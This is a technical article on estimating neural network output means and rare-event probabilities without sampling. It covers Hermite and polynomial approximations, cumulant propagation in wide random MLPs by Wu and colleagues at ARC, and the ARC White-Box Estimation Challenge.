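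ReLU's coefficients have exact formulas. For GELU and tanh, Wu and colleagues use Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which estimates an average from a weighted sum of the function's values, here at 100 fixed points. They concede that this step arguably involves sampling, though only for one-dimensional integrals.

### Least-squares, Chebyshev and Taylor approximation

Truncating a Hermite expansion gives the least-squares fit, which has the smallest mean squared error under the chosen Gaussian. Chebyshev, or uniform, approximation instead minimizes the largest error anywhere on an interval. Taylor approximation matches the function's value and derivatives at one point. Here is what each gives for ReLU at degree two, with the mean taken under a standard Gaussian:

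| Approximation | Polynomial | Mean | Value at z = 5 | Value at z = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU itself | – | 0.399 | 5 | 0 |
| Least squares | 0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z² | 0.399 | 7.69 | 2.69 |
| Uniform on [−3, 3] | 0.188 + 0.5z + 0.167z² | 0.354 | 6.85 | 1.85 |
| Uniform on [−10, 10] | 0.625 + 0.5z + 0.05z² | 0.675 | 4.38 | −0.63 |
| Taylor at z = 1 | z | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Least squares is the natural choice for estimating an average, because truncation leaves the mean exact. However, the mean is exact only under the distribution used for the fit. If the pre-activation actually has a standard deviation of 2, the quadratic above gives a mean of 0.997 instead of the true 0.798.

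The fit is also poor in the tails, where the Gaussian puts little weight on errors. A ReLU of a standard Gaussian exceeds 4 with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The quadratic already reaches 4 at z = 3.29, so it exceeds 4 with probability 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, about 16 times as often. A polynomial that matches the mean exactly and the variance to within a few percent can therefore be useless for estimating the probability of a rare output.

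Uniform approximation is safer when we know the range of the inputs but not their distribution. If the error is at most e on an interval, the error in the mean is at most e for every distribution on that interval, however the inputs depend on each other. For ReLU on [−R, R], the best quadratic has a maximum error of R/16, so a wider interval weakens the guarantee. At higher degrees the error falls only in proportion to one over the degree, again because of the kink. There is no guarantee outside the interval, where high-degree polynomials can grow very quickly.

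Taylor approximation is the least suited to averages. ReLU has no Taylor expansion at zero, and at any other point the expansion is either z or 0, depending on the side. A smooth function can fail too. GELU's Taylor series at zero converges for every input, but averaging it term by term under a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ gives

0.399 × (σ² − σ⁴/2 + 3σ⁶/8 − 5σ⁸/16 + …),

which diverges when σ is above 1. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the exact mean, which for a centered input is 0.399σ²/√(1 + σ²). The series compares with it as follows:

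| σ | Up to z² | Up to z⁴ | Up to z⁶ | Up to z⁸ | Exact mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.199 | 0.349 | 0.224 | 0.282 |
| 2 | 1.60 | −1.60 | 7.98 | −23.9 | 0.714 |

High powers of z have enormous averages under a Gaussian, and these come almost entirely from the tails, far from the point of expansion.

The same problem affects expansions of a whole network. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) expand a network's loss around the mean input to express the expected loss in terms of the means, covariances and higher moments of the data. They note that ReLU is not analytic, so the expansion requires a smooth substitute. They assume bounded inputs but say that finite moments of every order would be enough. The GELU example is a counterexample, because its Gaussian input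 has finite moments of every order.

### Converting a whole layer in closed form

Belrose and Rigg apply least squares to a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. They assume the input x is Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, or a mixture of such Gaussians. They justify the Gaussian on the grounds that it has the highest entropy of any distribution with that mean and covariance, so it adds no further assumptions about the data.

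With a single Gaussian, every pre-activation yᵢ is Gaussian too. The mean of each φ(yᵢ) follows from the one-dimensional formulas, and applying W₂ and b₂ gives the exact mean of the output. The best linear fit also requires the covariance between outputs and inputs, which comes from Stein's lemma:

Cov(φ(yᵢ), xⱼ) = Cov(yᵢ, xⱼ) E[φ′(yᵢ)].

Belrose and Rigg print this with E[φ(yᵢ)xⱼ] on the left, which is correct only if xⱼ has mean zero. For ReLU, E[φ′(yᵢ)] is the probability that unit i is on. The best linear fit to the layer is therefore the original network with each ReLU replaced by a straight line whose slope is that probability.

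At higher degrees, truncating each unit's expansion separately also gives the best fit to the whole layer, because a degree-k Hermite polynomial of one pre-activation is orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree in the inputs. Belrose and Rigg use a more general method that treats products of inputs as extra variables in a linear regression. It also covers gated linear units, which many recent transformers use. These units apply φ to one linear function of the input and multiply the result by another linear function. If φ is the identity, the layer is exactly quadratic and needs no approximation. Belrose and Rigg note that such layers perform about as well as gated layers with a nonlinear φ.

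They tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to recognize the handwritten digits of MNIST. They modeled the inputs as a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per digit. At the end of training, the quadratic explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs.

That quadratic was only partly derived in closed form. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and hence 307,720 squares and pairwise products, whose covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. The matrix is diagonal for a standard Gaussian, which makes the problem easy, but not for a mixture. Belrose and Rigg therefore computed the quadratic for standard Gaussian inputs and then adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. They also measured the fit on samples from the mixture rather than on real digits.

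MNIST is a favorable case for a Gaussian assumption. Belrose and colleagues had earlier generated fake images that matched only the mean and covariance of each class, with pixel values kept in the allowed range. The fake MNIST digits were clearly recognizable, but the fake images for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, looked nothing like their classes.

The fits capture something the network uses on real images. The linear fit responds to ten input directions, which Belrose and Rigg removed from the test images. Removing four reduced the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to about chance, although a person could still read the digits.

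The linear fit's unexplained variance fell for the first few hundred training steps, began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000, and kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic fit's unexplained variance stayed nearly constant over the same period, so the network was becoming more quadratic without adding much at higher degrees. If a quadratic fits poorly, the method offers little help, because the number of coefficients grows as the input dimension raised to the polynomial's degree. Belrose and Rigg regard degree two as the practical limit for layers with tens of thousands of dimensions.

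Earlier work had found a similar order in what networks learn about their data. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, reported that networks first classify inputs by their mean and covariance, and use higher-order statistics only later. Belrose and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on real images and tested them on images of one class altered to have the mean and covariance of another. Early in training, the networks assigned these images to the second class. They also did well on synthetic images that matched the real ones only in low-order statistics, but lost this ability with more training.

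These experiments concern the statistics a network relies on, whereas Belrose and Rigg measure the degree of the function it computes. The two are related because the average of a quadratic function depends only on the mean and covariance of its inputs. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) extends the idea to kernel regression, a simpler method that fits data using a fixed measure of similarity. If rotating the data does not change the similarity measure, kernel regression first learns functions close to Hermite polynomials that depend only on the data's covariance. This approximation is a theorem for Gaussian data and wide kernels, and it is accurate enough on real datasets to predict how error falls as the training set grows.

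### Degree growth when layers are composed

Substituting one layer's polynomial into the next multiplies their degrees, so degree d per layer becomes degree dᴸ after L layers. The number of monomials of degree D or less in n variables is roughly nᴰ/D! when D is much smaller than n. With quadratic activations and a width of 256, as in ARC's contest, the numbers are:

| Hidden layers | Degree | Monomials per output |
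|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33,153 |
| 2 | 4 | 186 million |
| 3 | 8 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 8 | 256 | 5 × 10¹⁵² |

We could avoid writing out the monomials by evaluating the polynomial layer by layer. This takes little compute for a single input, but finding the average this way means going back to sampling.

Even with unlimited memory, naive substitution would give poor answers. In a chain of ReLUs, one per layer, with each feeding directly into the next, the true mean after two layers is still 0.399, because the second ReLU leaves the first's nonnegative output unchanged. Applying the least-squares quadratic twice gives 0.496, because the second unit's input is no longer a standard Gaussian. If the quadratic is applied repeatedly to any value above about 2.01, the result grows without limit. About 2% of standard Gaussian inputs are that large, and after several layers they dominate the average.

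An estimator therefore has to discard some information at each layer and fit the next polynomial to the inputs that layer receives. It could truncate the composed polynomial to a fixed degree, but this loses the constants that the dropped terms would have produced later, as in the majority and parity examples. Wu and colleagues instead discard the polynomial and keep low-order statistics of the activations. They then compute new Hermite coefficients from each unit's estimated mean and variance, and treat each unit's variance separately from its covariances with other units.

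Dropping high-degree terms can work in wide random networks because most of the output's mean square is usually not near the maximum degree. Liang and Tran-Bach (2020), in *Mehler's Formula, Branching Process, and Compositional Kernels of Deep Neural Networks*, describe how the mean square is distributed across degrees using a branching process. The process starts with one individual, and each individual independently has k children with probability pₖ, the share of the activation function's mean square at Hermite degree k. In an infinitely wide random network with L layers, the share of the output's mean square at degree k equals the probability that the L-th generation has k members. This is because a term of degree k multiplies k factors from the previous layer, and their degrees add up as the numbers of children do.

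The average number of children is E[φ′(Z)²]/E[φ(Z)²], which is exactly 1 for ReLU and 1.47 for ReLU shifted to have mean zero. The average degree after eight layers is therefore far below 256 in both cases. It is still 1 for ReLU, counting its large constant term as degree zero, and 1.47⁸, or about 21, for the shifted version, as in the earlier calculation.

Liang and Tran-Bach report an average degree of 0.95 for ReLU instead of 1, mostly because they truncate the expansion at degree 20. The omitted terms account for only about 0.1% of ReLU's mean square but about 5% of its average degree. So a truncation error that is negligible for one statistic can be noticeable for another that gives more weight to high degrees.

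### Polynomial surrogates in transformers

*How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning* (2025) proves, for large transformers and under a Gaussian approximation, that some finite-degree polynomial activation in the MLP layers gives the same performance on new data as the original activation. The result concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. It does not provide a polynomial for a particular set of trained weights.

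*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) tests the simplest polynomial, a linear map, on trained language models. For each MLP layer, Balogh records the inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and fits a linear map to them by regularized least squares. The fit requires no Gaussian assumption, but it depends on samples, so it is not a mechanistic estimate. Balogh then replaces each layer with its linear map, one layer at a time, and measures the change in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token.

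| Model | Increase for the cheapest layer | Increase for the most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (without its first layer) | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

Balogh writes that every model has middle layers that can be replaced with less than 4% degradation, but in these figures that does not hold for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B. The layer whose replacement degrades the model most also varies in position. Among the layers tested, it is the first in Pythia-2.8B, the third in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, and the last in GPT-2 Medium, so we cannot infer that a layer is nearly linear from its position or from results on another model.

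Replacing several layers at once required further training. After fine-tuning, a version of GPT-2 Medium with four linear layers had 10.2% lower perplexity than the original model. Fine-tuning the unmodified model lowered perplexity by 14.8%, so most or all of the improvement came from the extra training. A version that used either the linear map or the full MLP for each token did slightly better than both, with a 17.3% reduction.

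Balogh's experiments with this kind of choice also show where the linear map fails. In GPT-2, a simple classifier could send 25% to 56% of tokens through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%, even though it was only slightly better than chance at predicting which tokens needed the full layer. The replacement made almost no difference for most tokens, and the increase in loss was concentrated in a small minority. A token's identity did not predict whether it was in this minority, since words that needed the nonlinearity in one set of Wikipedia articles mostly did not need it in another. The useful information came from the surrounding context. A linear surrogate can therefore leave the average loss almost unchanged while giving wrong outputs in a few contexts, and a rare output may occur only in contexts like these.

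## Carrying means, covariances and higher cumulants through the layers

An estimator can avoid the growth in degree by passing statistics of the activations from layer to layer, instead of a polynomial. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced this method, called cumulant propagation, for arithmetic circuits in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). It starts from the known input distribution, approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, and takes its estimate from the last layer's cumulants. Wu and colleagues developed it into an algorithm that beats Monte Carlo sampling on wide random MLPs.

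### What cumulants measure

The partition formula defines cumulants, written κ. To get the mean of a product, we list every way of dividing its factors into groups, multiply together the cumulants of the groups in each division, and add up the results. For one, two and three variables this gives

E[X] = κ(X)

E[XY] = κ(X, Y) + κ(X)κ(Y)

E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z).

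So κ(X) is the mean and κ(X, Y) is the covariance, or the variance if X and Y are the same variable. The third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is the part of E[XYZ] that means and covariances don't account for. It is 1 for the earlier example of three ±1 bits whose product is always +1, even though their means and covariances are all 0.

A joint cumulant is zero whenever its variables split into two independent groups. Dropping the cumulants above some order therefore means assuming that no further dependence exists, which can produce very large errors. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids by treating the row and column constraints as independent once every 3-by-3 box is valid. The estimate is about 15,000, but the true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

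Higher cumulants matter less in wide networks because of the central limit theorem. Cumulants of independent variables add, so a sum of n independent terms, each divided by √n, has an order-k cumulant of size at most about n^(1−k/2). Cumulants of order three and above shrink as n grows, and the sum approaches a Gaussian. Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, use this scaling to argue that a wide layer with independent random weights passes on mainly the Gaussian part of its input distribution.

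### From one layer to the next

Wu and colleagues first choose a maximum order K. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so their means are 0, their covariance matrix is the identity and all higher cumulants are 0. The algorithm then alternates between two kinds of step until it reaches the output.

At a weight matrix, each new number is zₐ = Σᵢ Wₐᵢxᵢ. Cumulants are linear in each of their arguments, so

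κ(zₐ, z_b) = Σᵢⱼ Wₐᵢ W_bⱼ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

with one more factor of W for each additional order. This step is exact and does not mix orders, and a bias term simply adds to the mean. It is also the most expensive step, because there are nᵏ cumulants of order k and multiplying in the weights takes on the order of nᵏ⁺¹ operations.

An activation function does mix orders. For the mean of a single unit, we expand φ in Hermite polynomials fitted to the mean and variance of that unit's pre-activation z, and then average:

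E[φ(z)] = c₀ + c₃κ₃/6 + c₄κ₄/24 + …

Here κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of z alone. If z is Gaussian, only c₀ remains. The terms in c₁ and c₂ vanish because the polynomials already match the mean and variance.

Covariances and higher cumulants follow a similar formula with many more terms, which Wu and colleagues organize with diagrams. Each activation function contributes a cluster of points, one for each factor in a term of its Hermite expansion, and each cumulant of the pre-activations links a group of points. A diagram counts only if these groups connect all the clusters. In addition, no group can consist of just one or two points from a single cluster, because the Hermite coefficients already account for each unit's mean and variance.

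We use Hermite expansions because of this last rule. With a Taylor expansion, we could keep adding factors of a unit's variance to any diagram, and variances do not shrink as the network widens. Infinitely many terms would be equally large, so any truncation would leave out too much. Fischer and colleagues use Taylor expansions with similar diagrams for smooth activation functions. For ReLU they switch to a Gram–Charlier expansion, which corrects a Gaussian density with Hermite polynomials and is equivalent to the approach here.

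### Tracking means and covariances

With K = 1, the algorithm carries a mean μᵢ for each unit and a single number v, the average variance in the layer. It starts with every μᵢ = 0 and v = 1, and then repeats these steps:

1. At a weight matrix, replace μᵢ with Σⱼ Wᵢⱼμⱼ, and set the variance of unit i to σᵢ² = v Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ².
2. At an activation function, compute aᵢ = E[φ(Y)] and bᵢ = E[φ(Y)²], where Y is Gaussian with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ².
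3. Replace μᵢ with aᵢ, and v with the average of bᵢ − aᵢ² over the layer.

The estimate is the set of means after the last weight matrix. One average variance is enough because each unit in the next layer sums n variances, weighted by squared weights of similar typical size, so most differences between units average out. The 2022 version of mean propagation tracked no variance.

The one-dimensional averages are easy to compute. For ReLU, aᵢ is the c₀ given earlier, and with α = μ/σ the mean square is bᵢ = (μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσg(α). Such formulas date back at least to *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks* (Frey and Hinton, 1999). *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) uses them to carry a separate mean and variance for every unit, but no covariances.

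With K = 2, the algorithm replaces v with a full covariance matrix V, which starts as the identity:

1. At a weight matrix, replace μ with Wμ and V with WVWᵀ.
2. At an activation function, compute aᵢ and bᵢ as before, with Vᵢᵢ as the variance. Also compute the degree-one Hermite coefficient cᵢ = E[φ(Y)(Y − μᵢ)]/Vᵢᵢ.
3. Replace μᵢ with aᵢ, each variance Vᵢᵢ with bᵢ − aᵢ², and each covariance Vᵢⱼ between different units with cᵢcⱼVᵢⱼ.

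If two ReLU units are each active half the time, both coefficients are 0.5, so the rule multiplies their covariance by 0.25.

A very small network shows what each version leaves out. Let the first layer compute z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.5x₁ + 0.866x₂, which are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.5. The second layer subtracts ReLU(z₂) from ReLU(z₁) and applies another ReLU to the difference. The estimates of the final mean are:

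| Method | Covariance of the two first-layer outputs | Final mean |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0 | 0.329 |
| K = 2 | 0.125 | 0.262 |
| Exact covariance, Gaussian difference | 0.145 | 0.249 |
| True values | 0.145 | 0.199 |

Including the covariance removes about half the error, and using its exact value helps only a little more. The rest of the error arises because the difference is far from Gaussian. The difference is exactly 0 one third of the time, when both units are off.

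Both versions are exact for networks with one hidden layer, whose pre-activations are Gaussian. In deeper networks, the error shrinks as width grows. If a unit sums n independent ReLU outputs, half with weight 1/√n and half with weight −1/√n, its fourth cumulant is 0.28/n. The term c₄κ₄/24 then lowers the mean after a ReLU by about 10% divided by n, or 0.04% at a width of 256.

By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, K = 1 takes less computation than two runs of a network with four hidden layers of width 256. K = 2 takes about as much as 730 runs, so it is worthwhile only if its mean squared error is less than 1/730 of the output's variance.

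### Why variances need separate treatment

The covariance rule for K = 2 is the first term of a series. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, prove that if zᵢ and zⱼ are jointly Gaussian,

Cov(φ(zᵢ), φ(zⱼ)) = Σₖ cₖ(i) cₖ(j) Vᵢⱼᵏ/k!, summed over k ≥ 1,

where cₖ(i) is the Hermite coefficient for unit i. The series follows from the same kind of orthogonality argument as the formula for noise stability. Earlier work had relied on approximations or on special cases, such as a closed form for ReLU with zero-mean inputs.

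Take two ReLUs whose standard Gaussian inputs have a correlation of 0.5. The degree-one term is 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.125, the degree-two term is 0.399² × 0.5²/2 = 0.0199, the degree-three term is 0 and the degree-four term is 0.0004. Together they make 0.1453, which matches the exact covariance to four decimal places. Here is how the series behaves at other correlations:

| Correlation | Degree one | Up to degree two | Up to degree four | Exact |
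|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.0156 | 0.0159 | 0.0159 | 0.0159 |
| 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.1449 | 0.1453 | 0.1453 |
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.3296 | 0.3362 | 0.3408 |

Wright and colleagues also varied the means of the two inputs between −5 and 5 while keeping the correlation at 0.5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four. An approximation from earlier work on Bayesian neural networks was off by as much as 0.116.

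In the last row of the table, both inputs are the same unit, so the covariance is a variance. Truncating at degree two gives 0.3296 instead of 0.3408, about 3% too low. Widening the network does not reduce this error, because a unit's correlation with itself is always 1. The correlation between two different units is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 at a width of 256. At that correlation, the degree-one term alone is within 2% of the exact value.

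*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) also computes the covariances between different units exactly. According to Wu and colleagues, doing so would barely change the error in wide random networks.

Cumulants of order three and above have the same problem whenever a unit appears more than once. Wu and colleagues solve it with power cumulants, which are joint cumulants of powers of different units' outputs. They treat φ², φ³ and so on as activation functions in their own right, with their own Hermite coefficients, and then recover the ordinary cumulants. Writing X and Y for the outputs of two different units, we have

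κ(X, X) = κ(X²) − κ(X)²

κ(X, X, Y) = κ(X², Y) − 2κ(X)κ(X, Y).

No unit appears twice in any cumulant on the right-hand side, so truncating the series for these cumulants causes only a small error. The first identity is the rule bᵢ − aᵢ² that the algorithm already uses for variances.

Wu and colleagues tested whether these details matter by removing them. Without power cumulants, the K = 2 algorithm computes variances from the degree-one term alone, so a ReLU with a standard Gaussian input gets a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. For K = 1, they stopped tracking the average variance and set every unit's variance to 1. With these changes, the error no longer fell as the networks became wider, and neither algorithm was competitive with sampling.

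### Third and higher orders

In a random network, Wu and colleagues prove the following limits on the typical sizes of the pre-activation cumulants, for polynomial activation functions and a fixed depth:

| Cumulant | Typical size | Smallest K that tracks it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a unit | 1 | 1, as an average |
| Covariance of two different units | n^(−1/2) | 2 |
| Third-order cumulant | 1/n | 3 |
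| Fourth-order, with indices in pairs | 1/n | 3, through one total |
| Other fourth-order cumulants | n^(−3/2) | 4 |

A fourth-order cumulant has paired indices if it has the form κ(zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ, zⱼ), where i and j may be equal. These cumulants are larger than others of the same order because their weights appear squared, so differences in the weights' signs cannot make terms cancel.

The K = 3 algorithm carries the means, the covariance matrix and an n-by-n-by-n array of third-order cumulants. For three different units, the main terms in the new third-order cumulant are

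c₁(i)c₁(j)c₁(k) κ(zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ) + c₂(i)c₁(j)c₁(k) VᵢⱼVᵢₖ + two similar terms with j or k in the place of i.

The first term passes on existing third-order dependence. The others create new dependence from covariances, even if the pre-activations are exactly Gaussian, because the quadratic part of unit i's activation function responds to the other two units jointly. Both kinds of term are of order 1/n, so neither is negligible. The algorithm also adds the κ₃ and κ₄ corrections to the means and includes the degree-two term in covariances between different units. In general, it drops terms whose mean square is of order n^(−K) or smaller.

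The corrections for K = 3 involve fourth-order cumulants, and storing all of them would take n⁴ numbers. But only those with paired indices are large enough to matter, and the next layer's weights average over them. The algorithm therefore stores only the full trace, Σᵢⱼ κ(xᵢ, xᵢ, xⱼ, xⱼ), and uses the next weight matrix to convert it into approximate fourth-order cumulants for the new units. Every odd K needs an extra number like this, which at K = 1 is the sum of the variances, from which we get v.

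Wu and colleagues also test two modifications. One, the augmented version, keeps more of the information from orders above K. For K = 3, it tracks all of the fourth-order array except the traceless part, which gives zero when we set any two indices equal and sum over them. This reduces the error by a constant factor and adds some computation.

The factorized version gives exactly the same estimate as the basic one, usually at a lower cost. For K = 3, it never writes out the n³ third-order cumulants. It stores three matrices A, B and C such that

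κ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) = Σₘ AᵢₘBⱼₘCₖₘ, averaged over the orderings of i, j and k.

Passing this array through a weight matrix W only requires computing the products WA, WB and WC. Each layer adds 6n columns to the matrices, so the number of operations for L layers grows as n³L² instead of n⁴L. Based on the leading terms of the operation counts, the factorized version needs about a fifth as many operations as the basic version at a width of 256 with four hidden layers. The advantage shrinks with depth because the matrices widen with each layer. There is nothing to factorize when K = 1 or K = 2.

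### How the error and cost grow

The main theoretical result is that tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order n^(−K). For K = 2, the largest neglected cumulants are of order 1/n, so the squared error is of order 1/n². The proof uses induction over the layers to show that neither the weight matrices nor the activation functions raise the errors above this order.

Wu and colleagues use the result to compare their algorithms with sampling. To reach a mean squared error of order ε², they choose the smallest K for which n^(−K) ≤ ε², so n^(K−1) is less than 1/ε². The basic algorithm takes on the order of n^(K+1) operations, which is at most of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. The factorized algorithm takes on the order of n^K operations, which is at most of order n/ε² and improves on sampling by a factor of n. The second theorem requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n²,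 because at lower accuracy K is 1 or 2 and factorization saves nothing.

Both theorems assume that the depth is fixed, the activation functions are polynomials and the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n. They also require ε to shrink no faster than some power of 1/n, so that K stays bounded. The theorems bound the average error over networks, not the error for any particular network.

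ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems do not cover the networks in the experiments. For activation functions like ReLU, the authors do not expect the infinite series to converge at a fixed width. They expect a fixed truncation to become accurate as the width grows, and they believe they could prove this with further work. ReLU's higher Hermite coefficients grow without bound as the variance of a pre-activation goes to zero, so a proof would have to rule out very small variances.

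### Tests on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using K from 1 to 4. They averaged the squared error over all outputs and five random draws of the weights. The reference values came from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples, so their error is only about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ of the output's variance.

At a width of 256, the factorized versions achieved these gains over sampling with the same number of operations:

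| Hidden layers | Result compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

With four hidden layers, the method beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results for GELU and tanh were similar to those for ReLU. The tanh networks needed bias terms because without them every output would have a mean of 0 by symmetry.

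In networks with four hidden layers, the error fell roughly as n^(−K) once the width n was large, as the theory predicts. In narrow networks, raising the order K sometimes increased the error, so K has to suit the width and depth of the network.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The counts also assume efficient code for symmetric arrays, whereas the actual program computes many entries more than once. On B200 GPUs, the method still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but its relative performance was generally worse than the operation counts suggest. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method is often slower than sampling in practice, and attributes much of this to unoptimized Python code that performs a small fraction of the operations but takes up most of the time.

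### Estimating rare events

To test rare events, Wu and colleagues used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a step function at a threshold of 3. They compared the factorized K = 3 algorithm with sampling that used similar compute, which allowed N = 5,695 samples. Sampling becomes worse than guessing zero at probabilities below 1/N, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, and it remained the best method tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller.

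The Hermite coefficients show why third-order cumulants matter so much here. Suppose the input to the step function has mean 0 and variance 1. If it is Gaussian, it exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. With the threshold at 3, c₃/6 is 0.0059, so a third cumulant of just 0.1 raises the estimated probability by 44%. With the threshold at 5, it would triple the estimate. The same third cumulant adds nothing to the mean of a centered ReLU at this order, because c₃ is 0. When a correction is large enough to triple the estimate, later terms may matter too. At low enough probabilities, none of the methods did much better than guessing zero.

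Two other baselines separate the effect of the third cumulant from the effect of avoiding samples. One estimates the mean and variance of the final pre-activation from a few thousand samples and assumes a Gaussian distribution. The other also estimates the third cumulant from samples and applies the Hermite correction. For probabilities below 1/N, the baseline with the third cumulant was more accurate than the Gaussian one, and cumulant propagation, which calculates the cumulants from the weights, was more accurate than both.

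### Using the estimate for training

Cumulant propagation produces a differentiable estimate, so gradient descent can use it in place of a sampled loss. The Alignment Research Center is interested in this because ordinary training may never sample a rare, dangerous event, so the network may never learn to avoid it. An estimate computed from the weights could, in principle, account for the event's probability even if training never samples it.

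As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, a process called distillation. Both had four hidden layers. To estimate the average squared difference between their outputs, the authors combined the two into one larger network that feeds the same input to both halves. They then applied the K = 2 algorithm and used the identity

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

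where A is an output of the teacher and B the matching output of the student.

The student learned successfully, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent using the same compute per step. The paper suggests two reasons. First, the error guarantees apply only to random weights, and training makes the student's weights less random. Second, sampling errors are independent from step to step and tend to cancel out during training, whereas the error in a propagated estimate is systematic and can keep pushing the weights in the same wrong direction.

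### Covariance propagation in trained networks

Wright and colleagues tested covariance propagation on a convolutional network trained to recognize MNIST digits. They added Gaussian noise to a test image and estimated the mean and variance of each of the ten outputs, repeating this 200 times. On average, the variance from 75,000 samples was 0.1% to 0.9% higher than the propagated value, and 38% to 73% higher than the estimate from an earlier method that approximates the network by a piecewise-linear function. Covariance propagation can therefore work well with trained weights, but each test covered only noise around one image. The distribution of inputs across all the digits would be much less Gaussian.

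Fischer and colleagues studied the full distribution of the data, with separate cumulants for each class. A network's expected squared error depends only on the mean and covariance of its outputs for each class. They found that on MNIST, means and covariances also captured most of the processing in the internal layers, while the first layer extracted some information from higher-order correlations between pixels. They also constructed a dataset whose classes differed only in cumulants of order three and above. A method that starts from only the means and covariances of such data cannot tell the classes apart, however accurately it treats the later layers. Training can also make particular higher-order cumulants important inside the network, and the Alignment Research Center expects that an algorithm for trained networks would need guidance on which ones to track.

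## How depth and width decide whether truncation beats sampling

The cumulant propagation algorithm of Wu and colleagues loses its advantage over sampling as networks get deeper. In 2026, ARC and the machine-learning contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on the algorithm in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. The first phase used networks with 32 layers, and most of the best-performing methods were variants of sampling. The second phase used wider, shallower networks, and one contestant's truncated cumulant method scored about 200 times better than plain sampling.

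### The contest

Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network without biases and returns the mean output of every neuron under standard Gaussian inputs. Only the last layer counts toward the ranking, and the reference values are averages over about a billion runs. A library called flopscope counts the program's arithmetic operations, C, against a budget, B. The score is the average over many networks of

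mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B).

Lower is better, and using less than a tenth of the budget brings no further advantage. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros.

A warm-up round used eight layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced the increase to 32. The settings changed again in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026):

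| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Budget in operations | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.20 × 10¹² |
| Budget in ordinary runs of the network | about 65,000 | about 65,500 |

Doubling the number of runs in plain sampling halves the error and doubles the compute, so the score stays the same at any compute budget above the 10% floor. Plain sampling scored 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ in Phase 1 (skye_nygaard, 2026, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*) and about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ in Phase 2 (504aldo, *Everything we tried*).

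ARC allowed sampling but strongly expected the best methods to avoid it entirely. A separate prize rewards the best algorithmic idea, and ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say the organizers are less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

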